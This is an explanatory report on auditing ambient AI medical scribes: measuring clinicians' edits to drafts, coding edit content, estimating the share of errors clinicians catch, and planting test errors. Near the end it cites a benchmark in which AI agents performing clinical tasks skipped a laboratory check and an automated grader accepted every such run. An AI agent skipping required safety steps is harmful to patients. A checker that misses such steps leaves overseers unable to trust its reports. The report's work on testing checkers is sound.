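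The paper's word counts don't reconcile. The results section gives 44,589 words for the drafts, while the abstract gives 44,489. Adding the 18,140 inserted words to 44,589 and subtracting the 2,274 deleted words gives 60,455, but the paper reports only 54,140 words in the signed notes. That lower total works out at 218 words per note, which is closer to the reported median of 203 than the 244 implied by the edits, so the edit counts are probably the less reliable figures. The software may have counted the new text in some replacements as additions but missed the deleted text. The notes clearly grew during editing, but the figures aren't reliable enough to calculate a percentage edited. The paper's estimate of the time the scribe saved relies on the same edit counts.

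The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US body that publishes guidance on testing medical AI, proposes measuring length change as the AI note's word count minus the physician's, divided by the physician's. Users in Melbourne added text overall, and the totals for drafts and signed notes give (44,589 − 54,140) ÷ 54,140, or about −18%. The residents in New York cut the average AI text from 282 words to 237, which gives +19%.

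CHAI has not set a pass/fail threshold. It suggests that reviewers look at notes that become much longer, especially if the extra words don't make them more complete or correct. That seems sensible, since an emergency note and a hospital course serve different purposes, and no single target length would suit both.

### Measuring the change in meaning

Since counting words misses what the words mean, several groups have tried to measure meaning directly. The most common method uses embeddings. A language model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors A and B is the cosine of the angle between them:

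cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|).

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the draft's vector is (3, 4) and the signed version's is (4, 3), then A · B is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. Subtracting this from 1 gives a change in meaning of 4%.

Small and colleagues calculated this for the hospital courses with BioClinicalBERT, a model trained on nearly two million clinical notes. The residents' edits changed the meaning of the AI texts by 2.4% on average and that of the physicians' texts by 4.9%. Both figures are far lower than the percentages edited, which fits the idea that much of the editing was rewording. But a reviewer can't tell from a figure of 2.4% whether the change involved a wrong drug or a clumsy sentence.

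Embeddings are also bad at catching the kind of error in the invented visit. A model learns what a word means largely from the words around it, and doctors write "denies" and "reports" in almost identical sentences. The two versions of the note share 199 of their 200 words, so their vectors will probably be very close. A score for the whole note can barely change even though the most important fact has been reversed.

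Comparing the note field by field helps somewhat. In *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*, the scribe filled in a structured form, and the researchers compared each field with the version the physician approved. They used cosine similarity for free text and scored a fixed-option field 0% if the physician had picked a different option. The overall score was the average of all fields, weighted equally. On a form with ten fields, one changed option lowers the score from 100% to 90%, however few characters differ. A corrected answer about chest pain would show up clearly, although a trivial field would count just as much. The researchers also point out that the score measures agreement with the physician, not accuracy. A wrong draft that the physician approves unchanged scores 100%.

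A more direct approach is to compare the medical facts in the two texts. Software could extract each finding from the draft and the signed version and count how many differ. Suppose the 200-word note contains eight findings:

| Change to the note | Words changed | Findings changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Denies" becomes "reports" | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Harmless rewording | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |

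The ranking is now in the right order, but this depends on the extraction software handling negation correctly, and negation is one of the things language models get wrong when they draft notes.

Augusto Garcia-Agundez and colleagues use several kinds of measure in *A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation*, a 2026 medRxiv preprint. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) describe these as lexical, semantic and clinical edit distances, which deal with wording, meaning and medical content. They call these distances coarse proxies. The distances can help a hospital track whether clinicians are making clinically meaningful edits, but they don't describe what the clinicians changed. Jinoos Yazdany, the framework's last author, is well placed to try it out because she heads a platform for monitoring AI in clinical care at the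 University of California, San Francisco, according to UCSF DoC-IT's *IMPACC News*.

Using several distances together helps separate changes in style from changes in clinical content. If a note has a high lexical distance but a low clinical one, the doctor probably reworded it to suit their own style. A person should read any note with a low lexical distance and a high clinical one, as in the chest-pain visit.

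### Sorting edits by content

The content analysis by Guo and colleagues is the most detailed study so far of what clinicians change in AI drafts. They sampled 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, written between September 2024 and August 2025 with two commercial scribes. Eight coders with a background in health informatics labelled the 713 edit units with 11 codes. A unit could get more than one code, so the percentages below total more than 100%.

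| What the edit touched | Edit units | Share of 713 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders (procedures, tests and labs) | 285 | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 216 | 30.3% |
| Medication | 195 | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 185 | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 135 | 18.9% |
| Social context | 127 | 17.8% |
| Names and demographics | 63 | 8.8% |
| Everyday or technical wording | 51 | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 32 | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 29 | 4.1% |
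| Empathy and politeness | 22 | 3.1% |

Clinicians' edits are mainly to clinical content. In one of the paper's examples, "Keppra one pump BID" became "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day). In others, "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy" and "due to" became "likely due to".

The edits in the table are not necessarily corrections of scribe errors, because the researchers had no audio and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. The sample also included only notes with at least one edited section, so it can't show how often clinicians edit drafts.

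The coders often disagreed, too. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement between two people after allowing for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The coders' average κ was 0.568, which the researchers call moderate. If two coders each applied the "orders" code to 40% of units at random, both would apply it to 16% and neither to 36%, so they would agree on 52%. At the same 40% rate, a κ of 0.568 means they agree on about 79% of units and disagree on about 21%. The coders at Irvine settled their disagreements by discussion, but another team could easily arrive at somewhat different percentages. A difference of two or three points between two products, or between this year and last, would therefore mean very little.

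Jeong and colleagues, from the scribe company Abridge and two US universities, instead divide changes into atomic edits, each the smallest change that comes from a single intention of the clinician. Suppose the doctor changes "denies" to "reports" in the history and, for the same reason, deletes "no cardiac symptoms" from the assessment. A diff lists two edits, but under this definition they are one. If she rewrites a sentence to correct a dose and to shorten the wording, the diff may show one edit where there are two atomic edits.

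They then separate clinical edits from non-clinical ones, such as a change of layout, and divide the clinical edits into five types:

- correcting a factual error
- adding something the draft omitted
- condensing
- making a statement more or less specific
- making a statement more or less certain

This is closer to what a hospital wants to know, because the first two types include most corrections. But only the clinician knows the reason for an edit, so software has to infer it from the text. Jeong and colleagues tested a language model on simulated edits to discharge summaries, and its labels for whether an edit was clinical matched the experts' in 18 of 24 cases. With that accuracy, software can do a first sort of thousands of edits, but a person should check the important ones.

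A hospital can also use simple rules to find many of the edits that need review. Guo and colleagues advise clinicians to verify medication names and doses, test and procedure details, patient identifiers and the certainty of diagnoses. Software can check for changes to much the same list, and to words such as "no", "denies", "left" and "right". Any such change would go to a reviewer, even if it involved a single character.

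### Why clinicians edit

The Irvine group also asked clinicians why they edit the drafts. In January and February 2026, Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians for about 45 minutes each (*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 2026). Half worked in primary care and half in other specialties, and most had used the scribe in more than 50 visits. The researchers showed them de-identified examples of real edits and asked what had probably prompted each one.

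The clinicians gave four main kinds of reason for editing the drafts. Twenty-six mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read, 25 mentioned adding the precision their specialty needs, and 25 mentioned billing, legal protection or matching a statement to the evidence. Only 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. These are counts of people, not edits, but they are a good reason not to treat every edit as a correction.

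Some of the accuracy problems were serious. One draft attributed a transplant to the patient when the patient's spouse had received it. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy orders, because a nurse had come into the room to talk about them.

Other edits had little to do with the scribe's mistakes. A neurosurgeon added the number of weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because the insurer would not approve an operation without that number. An oncologist listed details of a consent discussion for billing. If the patient and doctor never discussed these details, the scribe could not have included them.

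The same edit can also have different causes. Several clinicians said that the scribe turned their tentative statements into firm ones, such as recording a possible diagnosis as definite. A doctor who then adds "likely" is correcting an error. But clinicians also described hedging for legal protection, such as writing "low suspicion for lupus" where they might have said that it wasn't lupus. In that case, the draft may have recorded the doctor's words accurately. Both edits look similar in a diff, so the reviewer needs to know what the doctor said during the visit.

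Most of these clinicians used the scribe often and had agreed to be interviewed, so their reasons may differ from those of people who rarely use it or gave up on it.

### Differences between clinicians

Clinicians edit in very different ways, so comparing one with another is risky. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, studied 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections from 241 clinicians at Irvine, covering 34,726 encounters between December 2023 and April 2025. They counted only everyday and clinical terms before and after editing, using a dictionary that maps one to the other, such as "high blood pressure" to "hypertension".

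Clinicians mostly cut and condensed the drafts. Everyday terms fell by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1%, whereas clinical terms would have risen if clinicians had mainly been translating everyday language into medical language. They directly swapped only about 1% of the everyday terms they deleted for clinical equivalents.

Even that small share is approximate. The researchers counted a swap whenever an everyday term disappeared from a section and its clinical equivalent appeared anywhere in the same section, without aligning the sentences. The most frequent pairs included "therapy" to "treatment" and "medication" to "drug", which are not really translations into medical language.

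Cho and colleagues then grouped the 207 clinicians who had more than 10 sections each by editing style. They used k-means clustering, which sorts people into a number of groups that the researcher chooses in advance, in this case three. The groups were very unequal:

| Group | Clinicians | Average change in clinical terms | Sections with no change in terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate editors | 175 | −19.2 | 5.5% |
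| Heavy editors | 28 | −142.1 | 1.7% |
| Minimal editors | 4 | 0.0 | 100% |

The four minimal editors left the totals of the measured terms unchanged in every section, but this doesn't establish that they signed without reading. Correcting a dose changes a number but none of the measured terms, and replacing one everyday term with another scores zero because the measure compares totals. The four may also have received drafts that needed little correction, or read carefully and not minded a wordy note. Checking a sample of their notes against the source would be the way to find out.

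Medical, surgical and primary care clinicians did not differ significantly in how much they edited, so specialty did not explain the differences between individuals. A hospital that wants to notice when a clinician starts checking drafts less carefully will probably learn more by comparing her edits with her own earlier ones than with her department's average. A heavy editor who suddenly started to edit like a moderate one would not stand out in a departmental table.

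### What breaks the comparison

All of these methods assume that the two texts cover the same material in roughly the same order and that any difference is the clinician's response to the draft. In real notes, both assumptions are often false.

A diff has no operation for moving text, so it records a move as a deletion and an insertion. If a doctor moves a 30-word paragraph about the patient's job and home from the start of a 200-word note to the end, the diff deletes 30 words and inserts 30. The percentage edited is 60 ÷ 200 = 30%, although every word is the same. If she moves the paragraph past a single 10-word sentence, the shortest edit is to delete and reinsert that sentence. The percentage edited drops to 10%, and the diff marks the sentence as moved instead of the paragraph.

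Clinicians regularly move drafted text to other parts of the chart. In the notes that Guo and colleagues analysed, clinicians moved social and surgical history into separate labelled fields. The scribes drafted only the history of the present illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. If an audit covers only those four sections, text that a clinician moved elsewhere in the chart looks deleted.

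To detect moved text, the software can search all the insertions in the note for a close match to each deleted passage. It should label these passages as moved and keep them in the record, because some moves are corrections. One clinician interviewed at Irvine said the scribe had presented the clinician's diagnosis "as if the patient said it". Moving that sentence from the history to the assessment attributes the claim to the clinician instead of the patient, even though the wording stays the same.

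Many scribes let the clinician choose which parts of the draft to put in the note. Suppose a 200-word draft has 120 words of history and 80 words of assessment and plan. The doctor inserts the assessment and plan unchanged and writes her own 120-word history, which shares no words with the draft. Comparing the whole draft with the note gives 120 ÷ 200 = 60% edited, though she never edited anything. Comparing only the part she inserted gives 0%, which leaves out the 60% of the draft she rejected.

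The second method can make a scribe look much better than it is. Guo and colleagues report that some clinicians use the scribe only for the sections they consider reliable. An audit of inserted text would then leave out the sections clinicians trust least. The audit trail should record which sections the clinician inserted, and the hospital should report the share of sections inserted next to the percentage edited.

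The opposite problem occurs when the signed note contains text from elsewhere, such as a template, an earlier note or a table of blood results. A diff counts all of this as the doctor's additions to the draft. Marker lines like those around AI-generated text in the Melbourne notes could be a simple fix, since software can use them to find where the scribe's text begins and ends. They only work if the doctor types her additions between them.

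Clinicians also add facts that the scribe had no way of knowing. A patient may point to a rash without saying where it is. Some clinicians at Irvine now describe such things aloud ("It looks like there's a rash on your right arm") so that the scribe can pick them up. If the doctor doesn't, and later types "right arm" into the note, the scribe has done nothing wrong, but the diff shows the same insertion as it would if the patient had said "right arm" and the scribe had left it out. In the second case the edit is grounded, meaning that information the scribe had been given supports it, and the omission may be the scribe's error.

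The audit trail's timestamps can sometimes show that an addition didn't come from the conversation. If a doctor adds a potassium level at 4 pm, and the laboratory reported it at 3:50, it can't have been part of a conversation that morning. For most additions, though, a reviewer has to check the transcript or the audio.

Searching the transcript for matching words isn't always enough. Patients correct themselves, and clinicians told Guo and colleagues that a draft could keep the earlier version of a patient's account unless someone restated the later one. If a patient says early in a visit that she takes her tablets every day, and ten minutes later admits that she stopped in June, the transcript supports both versions. A reviewer who stops reading at the first statement will conclude that the draft was right and that the doctor introduced an error by changing it.

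## Finding the errors that clinicians did not correct

If a doctor signs a draft without editing it, the draft may have been correct, she may have read it and overlooked an error, or she may not have read it. To tell these cases apart, a hospital can check signed notes against the source or test clinicians on drafts with known errors.

### Four drafts with known errors

Biro and colleagues ran such a test in 2025, using AI-drafted replies to patients' portal messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the set-up. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 drafts, edited them if they wanted to, and "sent" them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

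- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. The average participant missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts.

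Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts without edits. Since 65% to 75% missed each error, between 20% and 40% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes the errors as "insufficiently addressed", so some of these physicians may have tried to fix them. A hospital that checked only unedited drafts would miss many of the remaining errors.

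In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% considered the drafts safe to use and 70% considered them accurate. These answers are understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had none of the known errors. But they show that a hospital can't measure the catch rate by asking clinicians whether they are happy with the drafts.

The one-third figure may not apply to visit notes. The physicians had never met these patients, whereas a doctor who reviews a scribe's draft was in the room and may remember what the patient said. The physicians may also have been less careful because nobody could come to harm. With only four errors, one unusually hard or easy example would change the average a lot. In the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, physicians reviewing their own dictation removed about half of the significant errors that reached them.

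It is also unclear whether omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements. O'Kane and colleagues suggest they may be, because the reader has to notice that something is absent. However, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions and factual errors at roughly the same rate.

### Automation bias

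Automation bias is one likely reason clinicians miss these errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the effect in radiology.

In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

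| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Training doesn't remove the effect either. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when a language model gave them incorrect recommendations, despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy.

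Both experiments involved advice about a diagnosis, whereas a visit note is mostly a record of what people said. But a scribe can still build trust through a long run of good drafts, as the first ten mammograms did. Biro and colleagues suspected this in their simulation, since complacency tends to increase with a system's reliability. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) adds that clinicians under time pressure may check less closely when notes appear "good enough", and that an uncorrected error can spread when someone copies the text into the next note.

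A better scribe therefore doesn't always lead to better notes. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and clinicians catch 60% of the errors, so 4% of signed notes contain an error. The vendor then halves the draft error rate to 5%. If clinicians check less carefully and catch only 20% of the errors, 4% of signed notes will still contain one.

### Edits and errors in the same pilot

Taylor and colleagues collected figures on both edits and errors during a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. The vendor could supply note-level editing figures for only 960 of them. In the median note, the physician changed 9.0% of the words, but averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians made no edits to 143 of the 960 notes (14.9%).

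The physicians also assessed 356 of their own drafts for safety. They recorded four types of error and rated from 0 to 5 how much harm each could cause if nobody corrected it.

| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts where the rating was 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination (content nobody had discussed) | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion (something said, but misattributed or wrongly included) | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
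| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained at least one error rated 4 or 5. One draft, for example, told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the physician's plan.

Physicians edited most drafts, but Taylor and colleagues did not link the safety ratings to the edits, so the results don't show whether physicians removed the 19 serious errors before signing. About a third of the assessed drafts (114) scored below the maximum for quality. If the same share of the 143 unedited notes had problems, about 46 flawed notes would have gone into the record. The true number may well be lower, since physicians have less reason to edit a good draft.

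The safety review may also have missed errors. Each physician assessed drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, without an independent check against a transcript. A physician who had forgotten that a patient mentioned a new symptom could overlook the omission both when signing the note and when completing the survey. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies use several reviewers and compare the notes with transcripts. They also recommend tracking the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes to catch any drop in physicians' vigilance early.

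### Counting errors against the source

Checking notes against what people said is less objective than it seems, because the result depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *One note in three*. They ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes, and used language models to find errors in three steps.

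First, Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, searched each note 12 times. Eleven searches each covered one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the last covered anything else. This produced 13,678 possible errors. Second, the same model discarded those it rated unimportant, leaving 5,898. Third, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately checked each remaining error against the note and the transcript. Both were instructed to reject an error if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements.

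After these steps, 618 findings remained, in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). Several searches could find the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead someone to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations that supposedly took place during telephone calls.

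The scribes had no access to patient records, which made some errors more likely than they would be in a hospital that supplies the patient's name and sex. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error drops to 24.8%.

Fox and colleagues then took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and compared the results under different review standards.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error |
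|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject where defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to reject where defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes were the same in every row, so a vendor and a hospital could honestly report error rates of 28% and 97% for the same scribe. This variation also helps explain why published audits disagree. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in the human-reviewed audits that Fox and colleagues examined, but only 23.1% in their own audit.

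Human checks did not show which standard was right. A physician among the authors accepted 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician accepted all 12 in a different sample. But they also accepted all 13 rejected candidates mixed into the samples. The strict standard may exclude many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible mistake. The authors work for a company that sells evaluation tools, though they have published their prompts and findings so that others can repeat the analysis.

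The study measured errors in drafts but did not test whether clinicians would have caught them. A hospital that wants to track uncorrected errors should define them in writing, with examples, before it begins, and keep the definition unchanged. It can also mix some unmarked notes from last year's audit into this year's. If reviewers find more errors in those notes than were found last year, their standard has changed.

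Language models are cheap enough to check every note, since finding and verifying the errors in all 565 notes cost about $530. However, they are poor at noticing omissions. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues gave models pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and measured how often a model gave the flawed note a lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight setups, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

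Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note worked better. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the notes without one. Another flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively. A checker like that could help a hospital choose notes for review, but it would miss most omissions, such as the father's heart attack in the invented visit. To estimate how many errors remain, the hospital still needs people to check a random sample of notes.

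### Estimating the catch rate

Suppose a hospital's clinicians sign 10,000 AI-drafted notes in three months. Reviewers sort the edits and find that clinicians corrected an error in 600 of the drafts. The reviewers then pick 400 signed notes at random, compare them with the audio, and find an uncorrected error in 16. For now, assume that no draft has more than one error.

Sixteen out of 400 is 4%, which suggests about 400 surviving errors in the 10,000 notes. The catch rate is therefore

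600 ÷ (600 + 400) = 60%.

Another random sample would probably give a slightly different answer. The 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 400, using the Wilson method, is about 2.5% to 6.4%, which corresponds to between 248 and 640 surviving errors and a catch rate between 48% and 71%. The range would be wider if the reviewers had estimated the 600 corrections from a sample of edits, or weren't sure which edits were corrections.

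The 400 notes must come from all the signed notes, including those that nobody edited. The reviewers also need the drafts, so that they can leave out any errors the doctors introduced.

If some notes have several errors, the reviewers should count errors instead of notes. For example, clinicians might have made 700 corrections in those 600 drafts, and the 16 notes might contain 24 surviving errors. The estimate would then be 600 surviving errors in all 10,000 notes, and a catch rate of 700 ÷ 1,300, or 54%.

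An overall catch rate can hide poor performance on serious errors. Clinicians might correct nearly every misspelled name but miss half the wrong doses. A separate rate for serious errors is therefore worth estimating, but it requires a larger sample. If only four of the 400 notes had a serious uncorrected error, the number of such notes in all 10,000 could be from about 40 to 250.

### When the number of corrections falls

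In the next three months, clinicians sign another 10,000 notes but correct only 300 errors. The scribe may have improved, or clinicians may be checking less carefully.

| | First three months | Scribe makes half as many errors | Clinicians catch half as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Corrected | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Surviving | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 30% |
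| Signed notes with an error | 4% | 2% | 7% |

The last two columns have the same number of corrections, so the hospital can't use that number to tell the two cases apart. But in a new random sample of 400 signed notes, reviewers would expect to find about 8 with a surviving error in the first case and 28 in the second. The confidence intervals for those results, 1.0% to 3.9% and 4.9% to 9.9%, don't overlap. In a sample of only 50 notes, reviewers would expect to find one in the first case and three or four in the second, and chance could easily reverse that order.

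Both changes can happen at once. If the drafts contained 750 errors and clinicians caught 40% of them, they would again make 300 corrections, and 4.5% of signed notes would have an error. The scribe would have improved and the checking would have become worse, but a hospital that looked only at the signed notes would see almost no change. To detect both changes, it needs the number of corrections and the number of surviving errors.

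Small changes are much harder to detect. If the drafts still had 1,000 errors but clinicians caught 50% of them instead of 60%, the share of signed notes with an error would rise from 4% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise by the usual statistical standard, reviewers would need to check about 6,700 notes in each period. At 20 minutes a note, that would take over 2,200 hours per period, compared with about 130 hours for a sample of 400. Most hospitals will therefore be able to detect only large drops in checking.

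### Estimating what the reviewers missed

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewers find every surviving error in their sample. But in the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, each annotator missed about a fifth of the errors that the other found, even with the recording. If two people review the same notes separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed.

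Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second group and see how many have marks. For errors, the formula is

N = n1 × n2 / m,

where n1 is the number of errors the first reviewer finds, n2 is the number the second finds, m is the number both find, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose each reviewer finds 12 errors in the 400 notes, and 8 of these are the same. Together they have found 12 + 12 − 8 = 16 different errors. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two thirds. If she found two thirds of all the errors, then her 12 must come from a total of 18:

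N = 12 × 12 / 8 = 18.

So the reviewers probably missed about two errors. Eighteen errors in 400 notes suggests 450 in all 10,000, which lowers the estimated catch rate from 60% to 57%.

This works only if the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first reviewer found it. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to find. A wrong dose in the note is easy to spot if the doctor said the dose clearly on the recording, but both reviewers might miss that the note omits a symptom mentioned only briefly. Suppose the 400 notes also contain 10 errors that neither reviewer can find. The numbers in the formula don't change, so the estimate is still 18, but the true total is 28. The real catch rate is then about 46% (600 out of 1,300).

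Most hard errors can be found, but they affect the estimate in a similar way to errors that are impossible to find. Each reviewer finds mostly easy errors, which the other is likely to find too. The overlap m is therefore too large compared with n1 and n2, and the estimate N is too low.

Amoei and colleagues discuss the same problem for a clinician and an AI model that check each other's diagnoses. In their hypothetical example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%. They also cite a 1986 software experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict.

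Replacing one human reviewer with a language model might reduce the overlap, since people and models can miss different things. But Amoei and colleagues warn that a hospital must test this on its own cases. If the person and the model both tend to miss omissions, the estimate will still be too low.

The two reviewers also have to work separately. In 58 cases from a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model and a clinician each listed possible diagnoses. The model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when the model answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. A reviewer who can see a colleague's marks may likewise end up agreeing with them, which increases m.

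The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer specialises in medication and the other in social history, they will find few of the same errors, and the formula will overestimate how many remain. The same happens if they describe one error differently and nobody notices, or if one of them marks things that aren't errors. Before using the formula, the reviewers should agree on which findings are real and which ones match. Even then, it is safer to treat the result as a rough minimum, because errors that are hard to find are so common.

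### Planting errors in live work

A hospital could avoid much of this estimation by planting errors in real drafts. If it changed one fact in each of 100 drafts and clinicians corrected 60, it could directly estimate the catch rate at about 60%, with a confidence interval of 50% to 69%. Nobody would have to listen to the audio to find the planted errors. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then notifies the screener that they were fake.

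One objection to planting errors in drafts is that a clinician may miss one, and the hospital will then have made the patient's record wrong. Testing baggage screeners with false weapons on an X-ray screen doesn't carry this risk, because the image doesn't change what is in the suitcase. Software could restore the correct text when the clinician signs, before anybody else sees the note. But that step could fail, and the clinician may already have acted on the false information, for instance by choosing a different drug because of an invented allergy.

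The hospital could plant only harmless errors, such as a wrong hobby in the social history. That would be safer, but it would mainly measure how well clinicians catch harmless errors. The hospital most needs to know how well they catch errors in doses, allergies and negated symptoms, which it shouldn't plant.

Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Clinicians who know about the programme may read more carefully while it lasts, or learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. If the hospital keeps the programme secret, it is deceiving its staff, who may lose trust in both the scribe and the hospital once they find out. Correcting planted errors also takes up some of the time the scribe was supposed to save.

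If a hospital goes ahead anyway, it should at least tell clinicians that some drafts will contain planted errors, without saying which. The audit trail would need to keep the scribe's original text next to the altered draft and label the change. Otherwise, a later reviewer would attribute the planted mistake to the scribe.

Tests outside live care avoid most of these problems. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers scripted 20 interpreter errors into simulated visits. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. The study tested the scribes, but a similar test could have clinicians review and sign the drafts. The scripts could include dangerous errors because no patient would depend on the notes.

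Planted errors also work well for testing automated checkers, which can't become suspicious or lose trust. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes such a test on records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grading program detected 91% of the planted faults, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A hospital that tests a note checker should look at the results for each type of error, since a high overall score can hide a type that the checker never catches.

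As a test of clinicians, simulated visits have the same weakness as the Biro experiment, because people may check more or less carefully when they know the patient isn't real. They are useful for comparing types of error, or two ways of displaying a draft. But to find out how many errors clinicians miss in routine care, the hospital still has to check a random sample of its signed notes against the audio.

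## Using the records to fix a deployed system

Once a hospital knows which errors its clinicians correct and which they miss, it can try to stop the scribe from making them. Reviewers group the errors by type, rank the groups by possible harm, and trace each group to its cause. The hospital or the vendor then changes one thing, runs stored visits through the new version, releases it, and checks whether the error rate falls. They then repeat the process with the next group.

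### From corrections to causes

Suppose clinicians correct 120 AI-drafted notes in a month. Fifty had misspelled names, 35 lacked details of the patient's history, 15 attributed a relative's illness to the patient, 12 had a wrong dose, and 8 were wrong about whether the patient had a symptom, as with "denies" in the chest-pain visit. If the hospital fixed the most common error first, it would start with the misspelled names.

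Reviewers could instead rate each type of error for the harm it would do if nobody corrected it, as the physicians at Davis did on a scale from 0 to 5. Sorting by harm first, then by count among types with the same rating, is safer than multiplying the two numbers. Multiplication would rank fifty misspellings rated 1 (a score of 50) above eight reversed symptoms rated 5 (a score of 40). The counts should include errors that the audit found clinicians had missed, because errors they rarely notice will hardly appear among their corrections.

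Clinicians' comments can also help, but most clinicians don't write them. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed feedback on Abridge's scribe at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Only 467 of 50,123 visits (0.93%) had a written comment, and these came from 55 of the 470 physicians. Software grouped the comments by similarity, and the researchers removed 77 that were unrelated to safety. The largest remaining group, 72 comments, was about wrong medication names, doses and instructions.

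The next largest group, with 67 comments, was about missing details in sleep medicine. It appears to come from one sleep specialist who commented a lot, so it doesn't show that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. A hospital should therefore count the clinicians who report a problem as well as the comments. Dai and colleagues also warn that there may be problems even when no one comments, since physicians may correct an error without reporting it.

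To find the cause of an error, reviewers look for the earliest record that contains it, then for what the affected notes have in common.

| Cause | What the records show | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The transcript differs from the audio | A better microphone or speech model |
| Speaker confusion | The words are right but belong to somebody else | Better speaker detection, or clearer instructions about who is who |
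| Prompt | The transcript is right, and the errors began with a new prompt version | New instructions |
| Template | The errors occur only in notes that use one template | A corrected template |
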